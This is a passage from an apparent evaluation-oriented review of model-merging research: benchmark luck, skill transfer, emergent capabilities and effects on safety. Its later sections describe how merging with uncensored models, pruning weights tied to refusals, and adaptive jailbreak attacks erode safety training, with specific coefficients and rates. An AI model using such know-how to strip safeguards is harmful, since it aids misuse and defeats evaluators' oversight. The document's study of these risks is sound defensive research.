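### Random merges and lucky merges

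Labonne also built automerger, a program that merged two models picked at random from the leaderboard's top 20. It used SLERP, which blends two models along an arc, 40% of the time. Otherwise it combined DARE and TIES, which drops some of each parent's changes to the base model and then resolves conflicts between those that remain. The program was meant more to collect data on merging than to produce good models.

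kosti, in *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, examined 110 of these merges, 61 made with SLERP and 49 with DARE-TIES. DARE-TIES produced slightly more bad models, but neither method was clearly better. Merges that did well on TruthfulQA tended to do worse on two of the other three benchmarks. TruthfulQA was one of the two tests that Hugging Face considered contaminated, so leaked answers could be the reason, although the test also measures something different from the others.

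The analysis gives no scores for the parents, so it cannot show whether random merging improved on them. Random pairing avoids one source of bias, since nobody chose a recipe after seeing its score. But the parents came from the leaderboard's top 20, and a successful merge could enter that group and become a parent itself. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* predicted that this cycle would produce models that fit the leaderboard's tests too closely.

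Choosing by score has this effect even if no questions have leaked. Suppose somebody makes 50 merges that are all equally good and tests each on 200 questions. Each merge can answer half of all such questions, but its score on any 200 will vary by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best merge would score about 58%. Its developer would see a gain of 8 points, and none of it would show up on new questions.

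This calculation assumes that the merges' errors are independent, which is unlikely. The merges all answer the same questions, so an easy set raises every score without helping one merge pull ahead. They may also have the same parents and so tend to make the same mistakes. If $a$ is the share of questions on which two merges are both right or both wrong, the correlation between their scores in this example is $2a - 1$, and the gain from luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{2 - 2a}$. With 90% agreement, that gain falls from 8 points to 3.6.

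A longer test also leaves less room for luck. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions:

| Equally good merges tried | Lucky gain, 200 questions, independent errors | Lucky gain, 200 questions, 90% agreement | Lucky gain, 1,319 questions, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 3.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |

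The leaderboard averaged six benchmarks. If each had as many questions as GSM8K, the best of 50 equally capable merges would have gained about 1.3 points by luck. That is enough to decide first place in a crowded ranking, but far too little to explain the nine-point gap the hobbyist described.

Shared parents can also make the problem worse. People chose parents that had scored well on the leaderboard, and some of those scores were partly luck on the same questions used to score the merges. A merge that answers like its parents inherits that luck, so all the merges may score too high. The remedy is to report the merge's score on questions that nobody used to choose either the merge or its parents.

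### What happens with ordinary fine-tuned models

Hitit and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They took four base models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected twelve public versions of each, fine-tuned for areas such as maths, medicine, finance and foreign languages. They merged random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, with 15 groups of each size, and also merged all twelve. They tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks and averaged the scores over the groups, so that one lucky merge could not determine the result.

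Of the six methods, only task arithmetic, which adds up the parents' task vectors, reliably produced a noticeable gain. The figures below are averages over the four base models:

| Models merged with task arithmetic | Share that beat the base model | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fine-tuned version by itself) | 25% | −1.11 points |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 points |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 points |
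| 6 | 100% | +0.74 points |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 points |

TIES had little effect on the average score, as did Model Stock, which pulls the merged model back towards the base when the parents disagree. Two newer methods that mathematically rework the combined weight change made the models steadily worse as the number of parents grew. A third, which strengthens the weaker parts of that change, did about as well as plain task arithmetic when there were twelve parents, but lost 4.5 points on average when there were two.

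The most successful method produced a plain average of the parent models, because the merging software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. If $n$ such vectors have the same length, their average is only $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long, so a merge of twelve moves about 29% as far from the base as one fine-tuned version does. Averaging shrinks damage peculiar to one version more than it shrinks improvements that several versions share. This would explain why the gains were dependable but small.

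Three-quarters of the fine-tuned versions scored below their own base model, so a merge could beat most of its parents by reversing some of the loss from fine-tuning. Large developers' models can also lose points this way. On the new leaderboard's graduate science questions, Hugging Face gave Meta's Llama 3 70B a score of 19.67 before chat training and 4.92 after, on a scale where guessing scores zero. If evaluators tested only the chat version of such a model, merging it with the original could produce a higher score than they measured without adding any new capability.

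It is less clear how often the merges beat their best parent. Hitit and colleagues report that merges of four or more models usually did for three of the four base models, by up to 1.72 points. The exception was the larger Llama model, where the merge of all twelve fine-tuned versions fell 0.58 points short. But the parent they used for comparison cannot have been the best one. For the smaller Qwen model, it scored 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, and nine of the twelve fine-tuned versions beat it. For each Llama model, two fine-tuned versions beat the parent used for comparison. The gains over the base model do not depend on this comparison, but the reported margins over the best parent are probably too large.

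Contamination is also possible here, because the researchers used models that other people had trained. The name of one Qwen version includes MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark that was also one of the sixteen tests. The model's developer presumably trained it on that benchmark's practice questions, which could raise its score even if no test questions leaked.

In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged three maths models and three medical models built on Qwen. In each subject, the merge of all six did about as well as a merge of only that subject's three specialists. This comparison does not show that the six-model merge outscored the best individual specialist.

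Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, did compare merges with both parents. They merged the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B with its maths version, and separately with its programming version, and tested the models on five of the six benchmarks from the second leaderboard. Most merges scored between their two parents. SLERP did best and beat both parents on some subtasks, while TIES and DARE-TIES often did worse than both. Two-model merges in the larger study also gained nothing on average, so a typical merge of two models probably scores between its parents.

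### Larger models and unfamiliar tasks

Larger models seem to merge better. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) made 384 merges from Google's PaLM-2 models, which had between 1 and 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned a specialist for each of eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, and merged two to eight specialists at a time. They tested the merges on those tasks and on four kinds that none of the specialists had trained on.

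On the specialists' own tasks, the merges usually did worse than the specialists, and how much worse depended on the starting model. When the specialists came from an ordinary 8-billion-weight PaLM-2, a merge of two kept 66% of their performance and a merge of eight kept 39%. When they came from a version already trained to follow instructions, the merges kept 91% and 86%. Larger models generally lost less, and at 64 billion weights the choice of merging method made little difference.

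On unfamiliar tasks, most merges beat the base model. The ordinary 64-billion-weight model improved by about 30%, which Yadav and colleagues attribute largely to the base model's weakness on such tasks. With the stronger starting point and more than six large specialists, the merge also beat a model trained on all eight kinds of task together. Choosing a merge by its score on the same tasks cannot explain these gains. But Yadav and colleagues did not report whether one of the specialists alone would have done as well, since they compared the merges with the base model and the jointly trained model.

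Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of today's best open-weight models, has almost 50 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. If the trend continues, merging models that large should do less damage than merging small ones, but that alone would not make the merged model better than its best parent.

### A search that beat every parent

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* reports a much larger gain. Researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They merged a Japanese model with two English maths models, WizardMath and Abel, all three based on Mistral 7B. Their program tried 1,000 recipes on 1,069 problems, and they tested the winner on 250 other problems:

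| Model | Correct answers to 250 Japanese maths problems |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| WizardMath (parent) | 18.4% |
| Abel (parent) | 30.0% |
| DARE-TIES merge with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best result from fine-tuning a parent on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Merge found by the search | 52.0% |

The search did not use the final problems, so a lucky choice of recipe cannot have inflated the 52.0%. The merged model beat its best parent by 22 points, and the standard error on 250 questions is about 3 points. In a similar experiment with two models of 13 billion weights, the merged model scored 31.2%, compared with 13.2% for the better parent. When eight irrelevant models were added, such as a German one and a biomedical one, a slightly modified search still produced a merged model that scored 40.8%.

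The parent models' scores understate their maths ability, because an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K problems in English. The merge mostly made existing ability usable in Japanese. A person who could translate the problems into English would probably have done better on most of them with WizardMath alone.

The separate test set does not rule out contamination either, because both sets of problems were translated from the GSM8K test. If a parent model trained on maths had memorised some of the English originals, the merged model might have been able to use those answers in Japanese.

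The merge also improved modestly on tests outside the search. It averaged 70.5 on nine Japanese language tasks, compared with 66.1 for the best parent, the Japanese model, and it beat all three parents on six of the nine. One of the tasks tested the same kind of maths as the search, and without it the lead over the Japanese model falls from 4.4 points to about 2.5. Most of the improvement was therefore in the skill that the search had targeted.

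Differences in method plausibly explain why the Sakana researchers found larger gains than the one-point gains of Hitit and colleagues. Hitit and colleagues merged random models and averaged the results over sixteen general tests. The Sakana researchers picked parent models with complementary skills, chose a task that required both skills, and searched for the recipe that did best on it. Someone merging models for a harmful purpose would work more like the Sakana researchers.

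### What general benchmarks can say about danger

None of these studies measured a dangerous capability, though some of their benchmarks overlap with one. The graduate science questions, for example, cover biology and chemistry, and a model that cannot answer them is unlikely to be much help with a sophisticated biological weapon. But most of the tests require one short answer, often chosen from a list, while a cyberattack can take dozens of steps that involve operating tools and noticing and correcting mistakes.

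Small differences in reliability can build up over such a task. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. The model succeeds in $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of its attempts. If a merge raises the rate for each step to 96%, it succeeds in 44%, and if the merge lowers the rate to 94%, it succeeds in 29%. A change of one point on a general benchmark could therefore accompany a large change in either direction on the dangerous task. Nobody can predict the direction from the benchmark, because it does not measure how reliably the model performs those steps.

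General benchmarks also contain few questions that a model would refuse to answer, so a merge that removed every refusal could leave the average score unchanged while making the model much more useful to a criminal.

An average score can also hide a gain in one skill, as happened in the experiments on merging collapse. The largest single improvement in the Hitit study was 13 points, on a test of reasoning about physical objects. It came from merging all twelve versions of the smaller Llama model using Iso-C, one of the two methods that did steadily more damage as parents were added. The same merge lowered the model's average score by 2.5 points.

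## Can weight arithmetic give a model a skill it lacked?

Weight arithmetic can copy a skill from one model to another, and it can sometimes combine two skills so that the merged model solves problems neither parent could. There is much less evidence that it can create a skill no parent had. This matters to evaluators because tests of the parents can reveal a skill that somebody later copies, but may not reveal one that appears only in the merged model.

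To show copying, an experimenter has to test both the model that supplies the skill (the donor) and the model that receives it. If the merge does no better than the donor, anyone who tested the donor already knew what the merge could do. To show combining, the task has to require both parents' skills, and the merge has to beat the better parent, preferably by answering questions that both parents got wrong. Creation is the hardest to show, because every parent has to fail the task even with good elicitation, and the merge has to do something that can't be explained by using one parent's skill and then the other's.

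### Copying a skill from a donor

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to copy the ability to reason in steps. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5, both fine-tuned on maths problems from GSM8K. One version had only learnt to imitate written solutions. The other had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Subtracting the first version from the second leaves the change due to reinforcement learning, which they call a reasoning vector:

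$$v = \theta_{\text{reinforcement}} - \theta_{\text{imitation}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{recipient}} + \alpha v$$

The recipients were the official chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and the coefficient $\alpha$ was 1. The benchmarks were GSM8K, HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, and BigBenchHard, a set of logic and tracking puzzles. Some runs included the prompt "Think step by step".

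| Test and model size | Recipient before | Donor, with prompt | Recipient plus vector | Recipient plus vector, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 45.1% | 46.8% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| GSM8K, 7 billion | 55.3% | 57.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| HumanEval, 1.5 billion | 54.9% | 51.8% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| HumanEval, 7 billion | 76.8% | 76.2% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| BigBenchHard, 1.5 billion | 6.7% | 16.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% |
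| BigBenchHard, 7 billion | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

With the same prompt, the merged recipient beat the donor on all three tests at both model sizes, so the donor's score was not an upper limit. But the lead on GSM8K was only about 3 points, and every figure comes from a single run. The recipient was already ahead of the donor on HumanEval before the merge. An evaluator who had tested the donor and allowed a margin of a few points would have predicted the merged model's maths score well enough.

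It is also unclear how much of the gain over the original recipient reflects added skill. Zbeeb and colleagues never tested the recipient with the prompt but without the vector, so the prompt may account for part of the rise from 45.1% to 50.0%. The largest gain, on BigBenchHard, started from a score of 6.7%, which is low enough to suggest that the small model often answered in the wrong format. Zbeeb and colleagues noticed that the vector made the format of answers more consistent.

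Subtracting the vector from the smaller model cut its GSM8K score to 33.4%, even with the prompt. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability. A control that subtracted a random change of the same size would make the evidence stronger, since damaging a network's weights usually lowers its scores. Better evidence comes from altered versions of GSM8K with irrelevant numbers, shuffled sentences or harder arithmetic. Without the prompt, the vector raised scores on all of them by about 3 points, which memorised answers would not easily explain.

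### Moving fine-tuning to another version

Developers often replace a base model with an improved version, and fine-tuning done on the old one sometimes carries over to the new one. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the change that Meta's chat training had made to the weights of one version of Llama and added it to the base model of another version. Both versions had 8 billion weights.

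| Model | MATH (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0, its own chat training | 28.8% | 31.5% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.0 base plus 3.1's chat training | 44.7% | 25.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1, its own chat training | 50.3% | 31.3% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 base plus 3.0's chat training | 29.9% | 32.6% | 83.3% |

Someone who evaluated the Llama 3.0 chat model at its release would have recorded 28.8% on MATH. Once Llama 3.1 came out, adding weights could produce a model with the old base that scored 44.7%. No test on release day could have found this elicitation gap of almost 16 points. But Llama 3.1 itself scored 50.3%, so someone who wanted a model that was good at maths would have used the new one.

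Transferring fine-tuning from an older model to a newer one could matter more. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 chat model on Turkish, which raised its score on a general knowledge test in that language from 30.8% to 43.2%. Adding the same weight changes to the Llama 3.1 chat model raised its score from 27.7% to 43.2%. In Malagasy, the newer model reached 32.3%, slightly above the fine-tuned older model's 30.8%, but in Sinhala the transfer did not help. A group that had fine-tuned an old model on hazardous material could try the same thing as soon as a better version appeared, without needing the training data again.

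The two versions of the model have to be close. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints from different stages of OLMo 2's training on the same maths data, then transferred the resulting weight changes between them. Adding the fourth checkpoint's change to the fifth gave 77.1% on GSM8K, slightly more than either checkpoint reached with its own fine-tuning. Adding the first checkpoint's change to the fifth cut the fifth's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. Adding the fifth's change to the first left the first near 12%, although fine-tuning it directly raised it to 45.1%. A weight change evidently adds the skill only when the model's existing weights can support it.

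Researchers are trying to relax this requirement. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents a way to transfer fine-tuning between versions without retraining or extra data, and suggests removing or repeating layers when the versions have different numbers of them.

### Going past a fine-tuned model

Extrapolation needs no second specialist, because it only moves a model's weights further in the direction that fine-tuning took them. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) describes an early version of the method. The user sets one number, and can choose it for a 7-billion-weight model on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

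The benefit usually rises and then falls. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports this pattern across seven fine-tuned models, with some setting that improved overall performance in each case. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, using the weights $W$ from two points in a training run:

$$W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \beta\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0}), \qquad \beta = \frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}$$

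The researchers applied the formula to checkpoints from steps 0 and 300. Scores on a set of competition maths problems peaked when they projected the weights to about step 900, which triples the original change ($\beta = 3$). This improved scores without the 600 extra steps of training.

In other experiments, going further made the models worse. Zbeeb and colleagues' small model scored 50.0% with a coefficient of 1 and 48.1% with 1.5. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that going beyond the official chat versions of released models damaged them catastrophically. One likely reason for the difference is that a checkpoint from early in training can still improve a lot, whereas developers usually train a model for release until further training stops helping.

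Hu and colleagues had more success blending the base and chat versions of a model. For Gemma 3 models with 12 billion and 27 billion weights, the best blend scored over 4 points higher than the chat version on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. The blends beat the base versions by less, because the base versions had outscored the chat versions by 2.6 and 1.6 points.

They also ran WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on the whole range of blends, and the scores stayed roughly constant. Hazardous knowledge has rarely been measured in merged models, and this result is some evidence that blending a model with its own base adds little of it. It is weaker evidence about merging with a specialist, and no evidence about whether a model can carry out a long task. A developer has both the base and chat versions before release,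 so it can test any point on the line between them, or beyond, without waiting to see what others publish.

### Combining two skills

Many merging experiments use *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the base model's weights stay fixed. An adapter works as a compact task vector, and people can add two of them to the same base model.

*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained one adapter on maths and another on programming, then merged them. It tested the models on GSM-Hard, which has problems like those in GSM8K but with awkward numbers, such as pies cut into 425,558 pieces each. The model has to work out the method and write a Python program to do the calculation, so it needs both skills. The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the programming model 8.0%, the maths model 14.2% and the merged model 21.1%. A model trained on both datasets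 together solved 18.8%.

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merge must have solved problems that neither parent could, amounting to at least 5% of the total. The programming adapter added 2.1 points to the base model's score and the maths adapter added 8.3, so together the parents could have solved at most 16.3% of the problems. This assumes that both parents could still solve every problem the base model could. If fine-tuning had made them lose the ability to solve some of those, together they could have solved up to 22.2%, more than the merge did. The merge clearly outscored each parent, but only a comparison of individual answers could show that it solved problems neither of them could.

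*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* includes such a comparison for its Japanese maths merge. The merge solved several problems that all three parents had failed, though the parents may have failed some of them by not answering in Japanese. The recipe mattered a great deal, since a TIES merge of the same parents with standard settings solved only 4.4% of the problems, fewer than the weakest parent. Prabhakar and colleagues also had to tune their recipe, by briefly training two coefficients for each layer on a small sample of the data. Equal coefficients did worse, so this training contributed to their result.

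Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, merged whole models instead of adapters. They blended a finance model and a maths model each with their shared base, Llama 3 8B, and then merged the two blends. Across 18 financial tasks, the merged model averaged 38.9, against 36.5 for the better of the two blends. They chose the coefficients using scores on the same benchmark, so luck may account for a little of the gain.

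The merged model correctly answered one question that both the finance and maths models got wrong. The question asked for the change in an investment from −$46 million to $20 million. The finance model took the wrong figure from the table, and the maths model wrote about something else. The merged model found both figures and answered 66. On the next question, the maths model correctly calculated a revenue increase of 79.5%, but the merged model added an unnecessary adjustment and answered 0.81%. Adding a third model, specialised in Japanese, lowered the average score.

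AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, are closer to what a dangerous capability evaluation measures. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning. One was trained for programming, one for using tools and one for remembering long texts. The programming agent's training had changed only 3.2% of the weights. They averaged only the weights that two or more agents had changed, and kept changes made by a single agent at full strength or slightly above to avoid diluting them. The merged model had the best score on 9 of 12 tasks, ahead of even the three original agents.

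Part of that lead may come from strengthening each agent's own changes, a form of extrapolation, rather than from combining the agents' skills. Still, the result is relevant to current models because many of them have had extensive reinforcement learning. Companies that merge their own models may aim lower. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses from the Canadian company Cohere, describes merging specialist models into one that stays close to each specialist's performance.

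No theory predicts when a merge will outperform its parents, and Song and Zheng list the conditions under which it provably does as an open question. Ueda and colleagues found that merging parents with more similar weights usually produced larger gains over the parents' average, but similarity did not predict whether the merge would beat the better parent.

### A skill that neither parent had

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested more directly whether merging can create a skill. They used *activation oracles*, adapters that let a language model read another model's hidden states and answer questions about them. One parent was trained to classify hidden states, and the other to answer questions about the instructions a model had received. A third oracle was trained on both tasks.

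The test was to find a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal. None of the oracles had trained on this task, and Zhou and Rodolà excluded prompts for which the base model alone revealed the word.

| Oracle (built on Qwen3-8B) | Secret words found |
|---|---|
| Better of the two parents | at most 9.5% |
| Merges of the two parents | 6.2% to 12.6% |
| Trained on both tasks together | 23.7% |

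After correcting for guessing, the best merge recovered 84% of the jointly trained model's skill at classification, but it recovered only 53% of that model's success with secret words. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create a capability that is weak in both parents and strong only after joint training.

Their explanation is geometric. Call the parents' changes to the base model $C$ and $L$, and the jointly trained oracle's change $D$. Every weighted merge has the form $\alpha C + \beta L$, so all the possible merges lie on a flat plane. The merge closest to the jointly trained oracle is the one that minimises

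$$\lVert D - \alpha C - \beta L\rVert^2$$

Suppose the parents' changes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the joint change is (0.43, 0.43, 0.79). A merge can match the first two numbers, but its third will always be zero. Those two numbers account for about 37% of the joint change's squared length. Zhou and Rodolà measured 37% for Qwen3-8B and 30% for Gemma 2 9B. Choosing separate coefficients for each part of the network raised the figures only to 40% and 33%. The parents' changes were almost at right angles, so the shortfall was not due to conflicts between them that a better merging method could resolve.

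The part that merging could not reach was necessary for the skill but useless alone. The base model found no secret words when only that part was added. Gradually adding it to the closest merge raised success almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

This is good evidence that the merges they tried could not match joint training, but it does not prove that no merge could. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a point on the plane could be far from the jointly trained oracle and still have its skill. Distance was an imperfect guide in classification, where merges kept most of the skill even though they could reproduce well under half of the weight change from joint training. When Zhou and Rodolà set separate coefficients for each part of the network, they chose values that brought the merge close to the jointly trained weights and did not search for values that found the most secret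 words. That search would be worth trying, since Prabhakar and colleagues gained from tuning coefficients layer by layer.

The best merge also found about a third more secret words than the better parent, 12.6% against 9.5%. Zhou and Rodolà mainly compare merging with joint training, but the smaller difference between the merge and its better parent would matter to an evaluator who had tested only the parents. The improvement could be partly luck, because 12.6% was the best of several merges. An attacker could also add a third model whose training supplied some of the missing direction, or fine-tune the merge, which can move it off the plane.

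### Shared and unshared traits

Zhou and Rodolà also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, even though it was not deliberately trained to do so. They merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. Both adapters showed this broader misbehaviour.

Merges of the two kept 83% to 96% of their shared broad misbehaviour at every mixing ratio tested, on both Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. An equal mix with a harmless adapter kept 1% on Qwen and none on Llama.

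When only one parent had the trait, the broad misbehaviour faded faster than the narrow behaviour that developers had trained into that parent. With 40% of a harmless adapter mixed into the medical one on Qwen, the model kept 10% of its broad misbehaviour but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven mixing ratios, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misbehaviour survived significantly better in none. The narrow behaviour also survived better when Zhou and Rodolà deleted random parts of an adapter without merging anything, which suggests that it is stored more redundantly in the weights. Someone who tests a merged model only for broad misbehaviour could therefore miss the narrow harm that remains.

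In these mixes, increasing one adapter's share always reduced the other's, but merging does not require this. In the Japanese maths merge, the search chose coefficients for the three parents that added up to almost 2, so a skill that only one parent has may fade more slowly than these figures suggest.

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, not whole models, and used models from three families with 8 to 14 billion weights. They tested no dangerous capability, such as planning a cyberattack. Finding a secret word in hidden states is an unusual task, and a skill closer to what the parent models were trained to do might combine more easily.

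### When each parent supplies a missing step

Suppose a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins the attempt. One parent model gets each of eight steps right 95% of the time but each of the other two only 5% of the time, so it completes the task in about 0.2% of attempts. The second parent is good at those two steps and bad at the other eight, so it almost never succeeds. A merged model that got each step right 90% of the time would complete the task in 35% of attempts ($0.9^{10}$), even though it would be worse at each step than whichever parent is better at that step. Testing either parent on the whole task would have given almost no warning of this.

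It is uncertain whether real merges can give a model a skill it lacked. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran a simple two-step test. One adapter learnt invented facts about who was married to whom, and the other learnt where the spouses lived. The combined model then had to say where a person's spouse lived. With only these two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10%, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

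Chen and colleagues explain this with a proof for a very simple network. Each adapter changes the network's response to one kind of question. The combined question partly resembles both kinds, so it triggers both changes. The network then blends the two answers instead of using the first to look up the second.

The results improved when both adapters had also trained on worked examples of two-step questions about other people. These figures are for six models with 3 to 70 billion weights:

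| Extra training data in the adapters | Correct two-step answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 9% |
| Two-step questions with answers only | 1% to 12% |
| Worked examples, in one adapter only | 9% to 35% |
| Worked examples linking other kinds of facts, in both | 43% to 92% |
| Worked examples linking the same kinds of facts, in both | 74% to 95% |

These tests used a method that keeps the adapters separate and sets how much to use each one as the model runs, which is more flexible than a fixed merge. The adapters evidently had to be trained on examples of linking facts, but not necessarily the same kinds of facts. Public models fine-tuned on many worked solutions might therefore combine better than the bare adapters did. Three of the six base models had already learnt to reason at length and still scored below 10% without the extra examples, so training in the base model alone was not enough.

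A criminal does not need a merge for a task whose steps can be done separately, because they could give each step to whichever parent model is better at it and pass the result along. In the invented example, this would succeed in $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of attempts, compared with 35% for the merge. Merging is more useful when a single piece of reasoning requires both skills, as when a model debugging an attack has to understand both the program and the unusual hardware it runs on.

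## What does merging do to a model's refusals?

Merging changes refusals more easily than it adds skills. People publish "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, altered to rarely refuse. Merging a model with one of these makes it comply with far more harmful requests and can leave its other abilities intact. Merging with a harmless specialist model can also weaken refusals, but only on some base models.

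### Why refusals can go while knowledge stays

A model needs much less stored information to decline a chemistry question than to answer it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 3% of the weights in the chat versions of Llama 2 mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. Disabling those weights raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from zero to over 90%, and hardly changed their scores on general tests. The researchers counted any answer without the usual refusal phrases as a success, so some of those answers may have been useless.

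When Wei and colleagues froze these weights and fine-tuned the rest of the model, the refusals survived only if the fine-tuning made minor changes. Fine-tuning may create new routes through the network that bypass the original safeguard.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that safety has a separate place in the weights. In its experiments, the directions of weight change that most affected harmful answers also strongly affected useful ones. Both findings could be right, because recognising a harmful request takes general knowledge that the model also uses for other tasks, while the final step of declining may depend on relatively few weights.

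Hu and colleagues blended chat models with the corresponding base models and measured toxicity and hazardous knowledge. The chat version of Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4 on ToxiGen, a hate speech safety test, while the base model scored 43.2. Mixing in just 10% of the base model cut the chat version's score to 58.2, about two-thirds of the way down to the base model's. On WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons, the same blend scored 58.3%, against 56.4% for the chat version. ToxiGen does not test refusals directly, but we would expect these results if safety training is easier to dilute than knowledge.

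Hu and colleagues argue that these blends add no new risk because the base model is already public and any blend is at least as safe. Their results don't quite support this. Some blends scored up to 2.6 points above the base on WMDP, and most of the Qwen blends did slightly worse than the base on ToxiGen, though these differences are small enough to be noise. The argument also doesn't cover merges with a third model.

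### Merging with an uncensored or a harmless model

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that merging specialist models into a well-aligned model without regard to safety made it less safe. To counter this, they added artificial safety examples to the data used to optimise each merge. They measured safety by having a classifier judge the models' answers to a fixed list of prompts. Ma, Shi and colleagues, in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), consider such tests misleading because a real attacker who meets a refusal will try something else.

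Ma and colleagues tested 120 merges in their benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench. They started from the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and merged each with either a maths fine-tune or an uncensored one, using four methods and five coefficients. They gave every merge 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. An answer counted as harmful only if two classifier models both judged it harmful. This rule matched the researchers' own labels on 84 of 100 answers.

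| Base model | Harmful answers before merging | After merging with maths | After merging with an uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5% | 8.3% to 18.0% | 24.2% to 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 6.0% to 8.3% | 17.7% to 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.3% | 50.0% to 66.5% | 50.7% to 65.2% |

The four merging methods never differed by more than 3.5 percentage points in their rate of harmful answers under the same conditions, and the coefficient mattered much more. With the uncensored parent, Qwen's rate averaged 26% at a coefficient of 0.2 and 61% at 1. At 0.6, one of these merges gave harmful answers to 46% of the requests and still solved 80% of the GSM8K maths problems, the same share as before the merge.

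Adding a single task vector to the base with a coefficient of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned parent. Someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse can therefore download the uncensored version instead of merging. Merging becomes useful when they also want a skill from a third model.

Mistral already answered almost half the requests before merging, and even the maths fine-tune made it worse. On the other two models, the maths merges appeared safer than the originals, but Ma and colleagues put this down mostly to scoring errors on requests to reproduce copyrighted text and do not regard it as a real benefit. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of 81 models' scores, found that HarmBench does not measure one general tendency to refuse. Small differences between merges could therefore depend on which kinds of request the test includes, but the rise from 20% to 61% is far too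 large to be explained that way.

### Attacks that adapt to the model

Ma and colleagues suspected that merging might damage refusals in a way that a fixed list of prompts would miss. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model might still decline a plain request but comply when a user persists. To test this, they tried several known attacks on 50 of the requests. One uses a program to search for added text that defeats the refusal, and another tries a handful of publicly known ways to disguise a request.

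The search attack raised the rate of harmful answers from Qwen's maths merges by 14 to 24 percentage points, to between 28% and 38%. It had little effect on Llama's maths merges, whose rate never exceeded 12%, even though the two sets had looked similarly safe on the fixed list. The disguised requests were more effective, succeeding 66% to 76% of the time against Qwen's maths merges and 22% to 24% against Llama's.

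Ma and colleagues then tried the disguised requests on three more base models:

| Base model | Fixed list, before merging | Fixed list, maths merge | Disguised requests, before merging | Disguised requests, maths merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 10% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8% | 14% | 54% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 2% | 64% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 14% | 16% | 14% |

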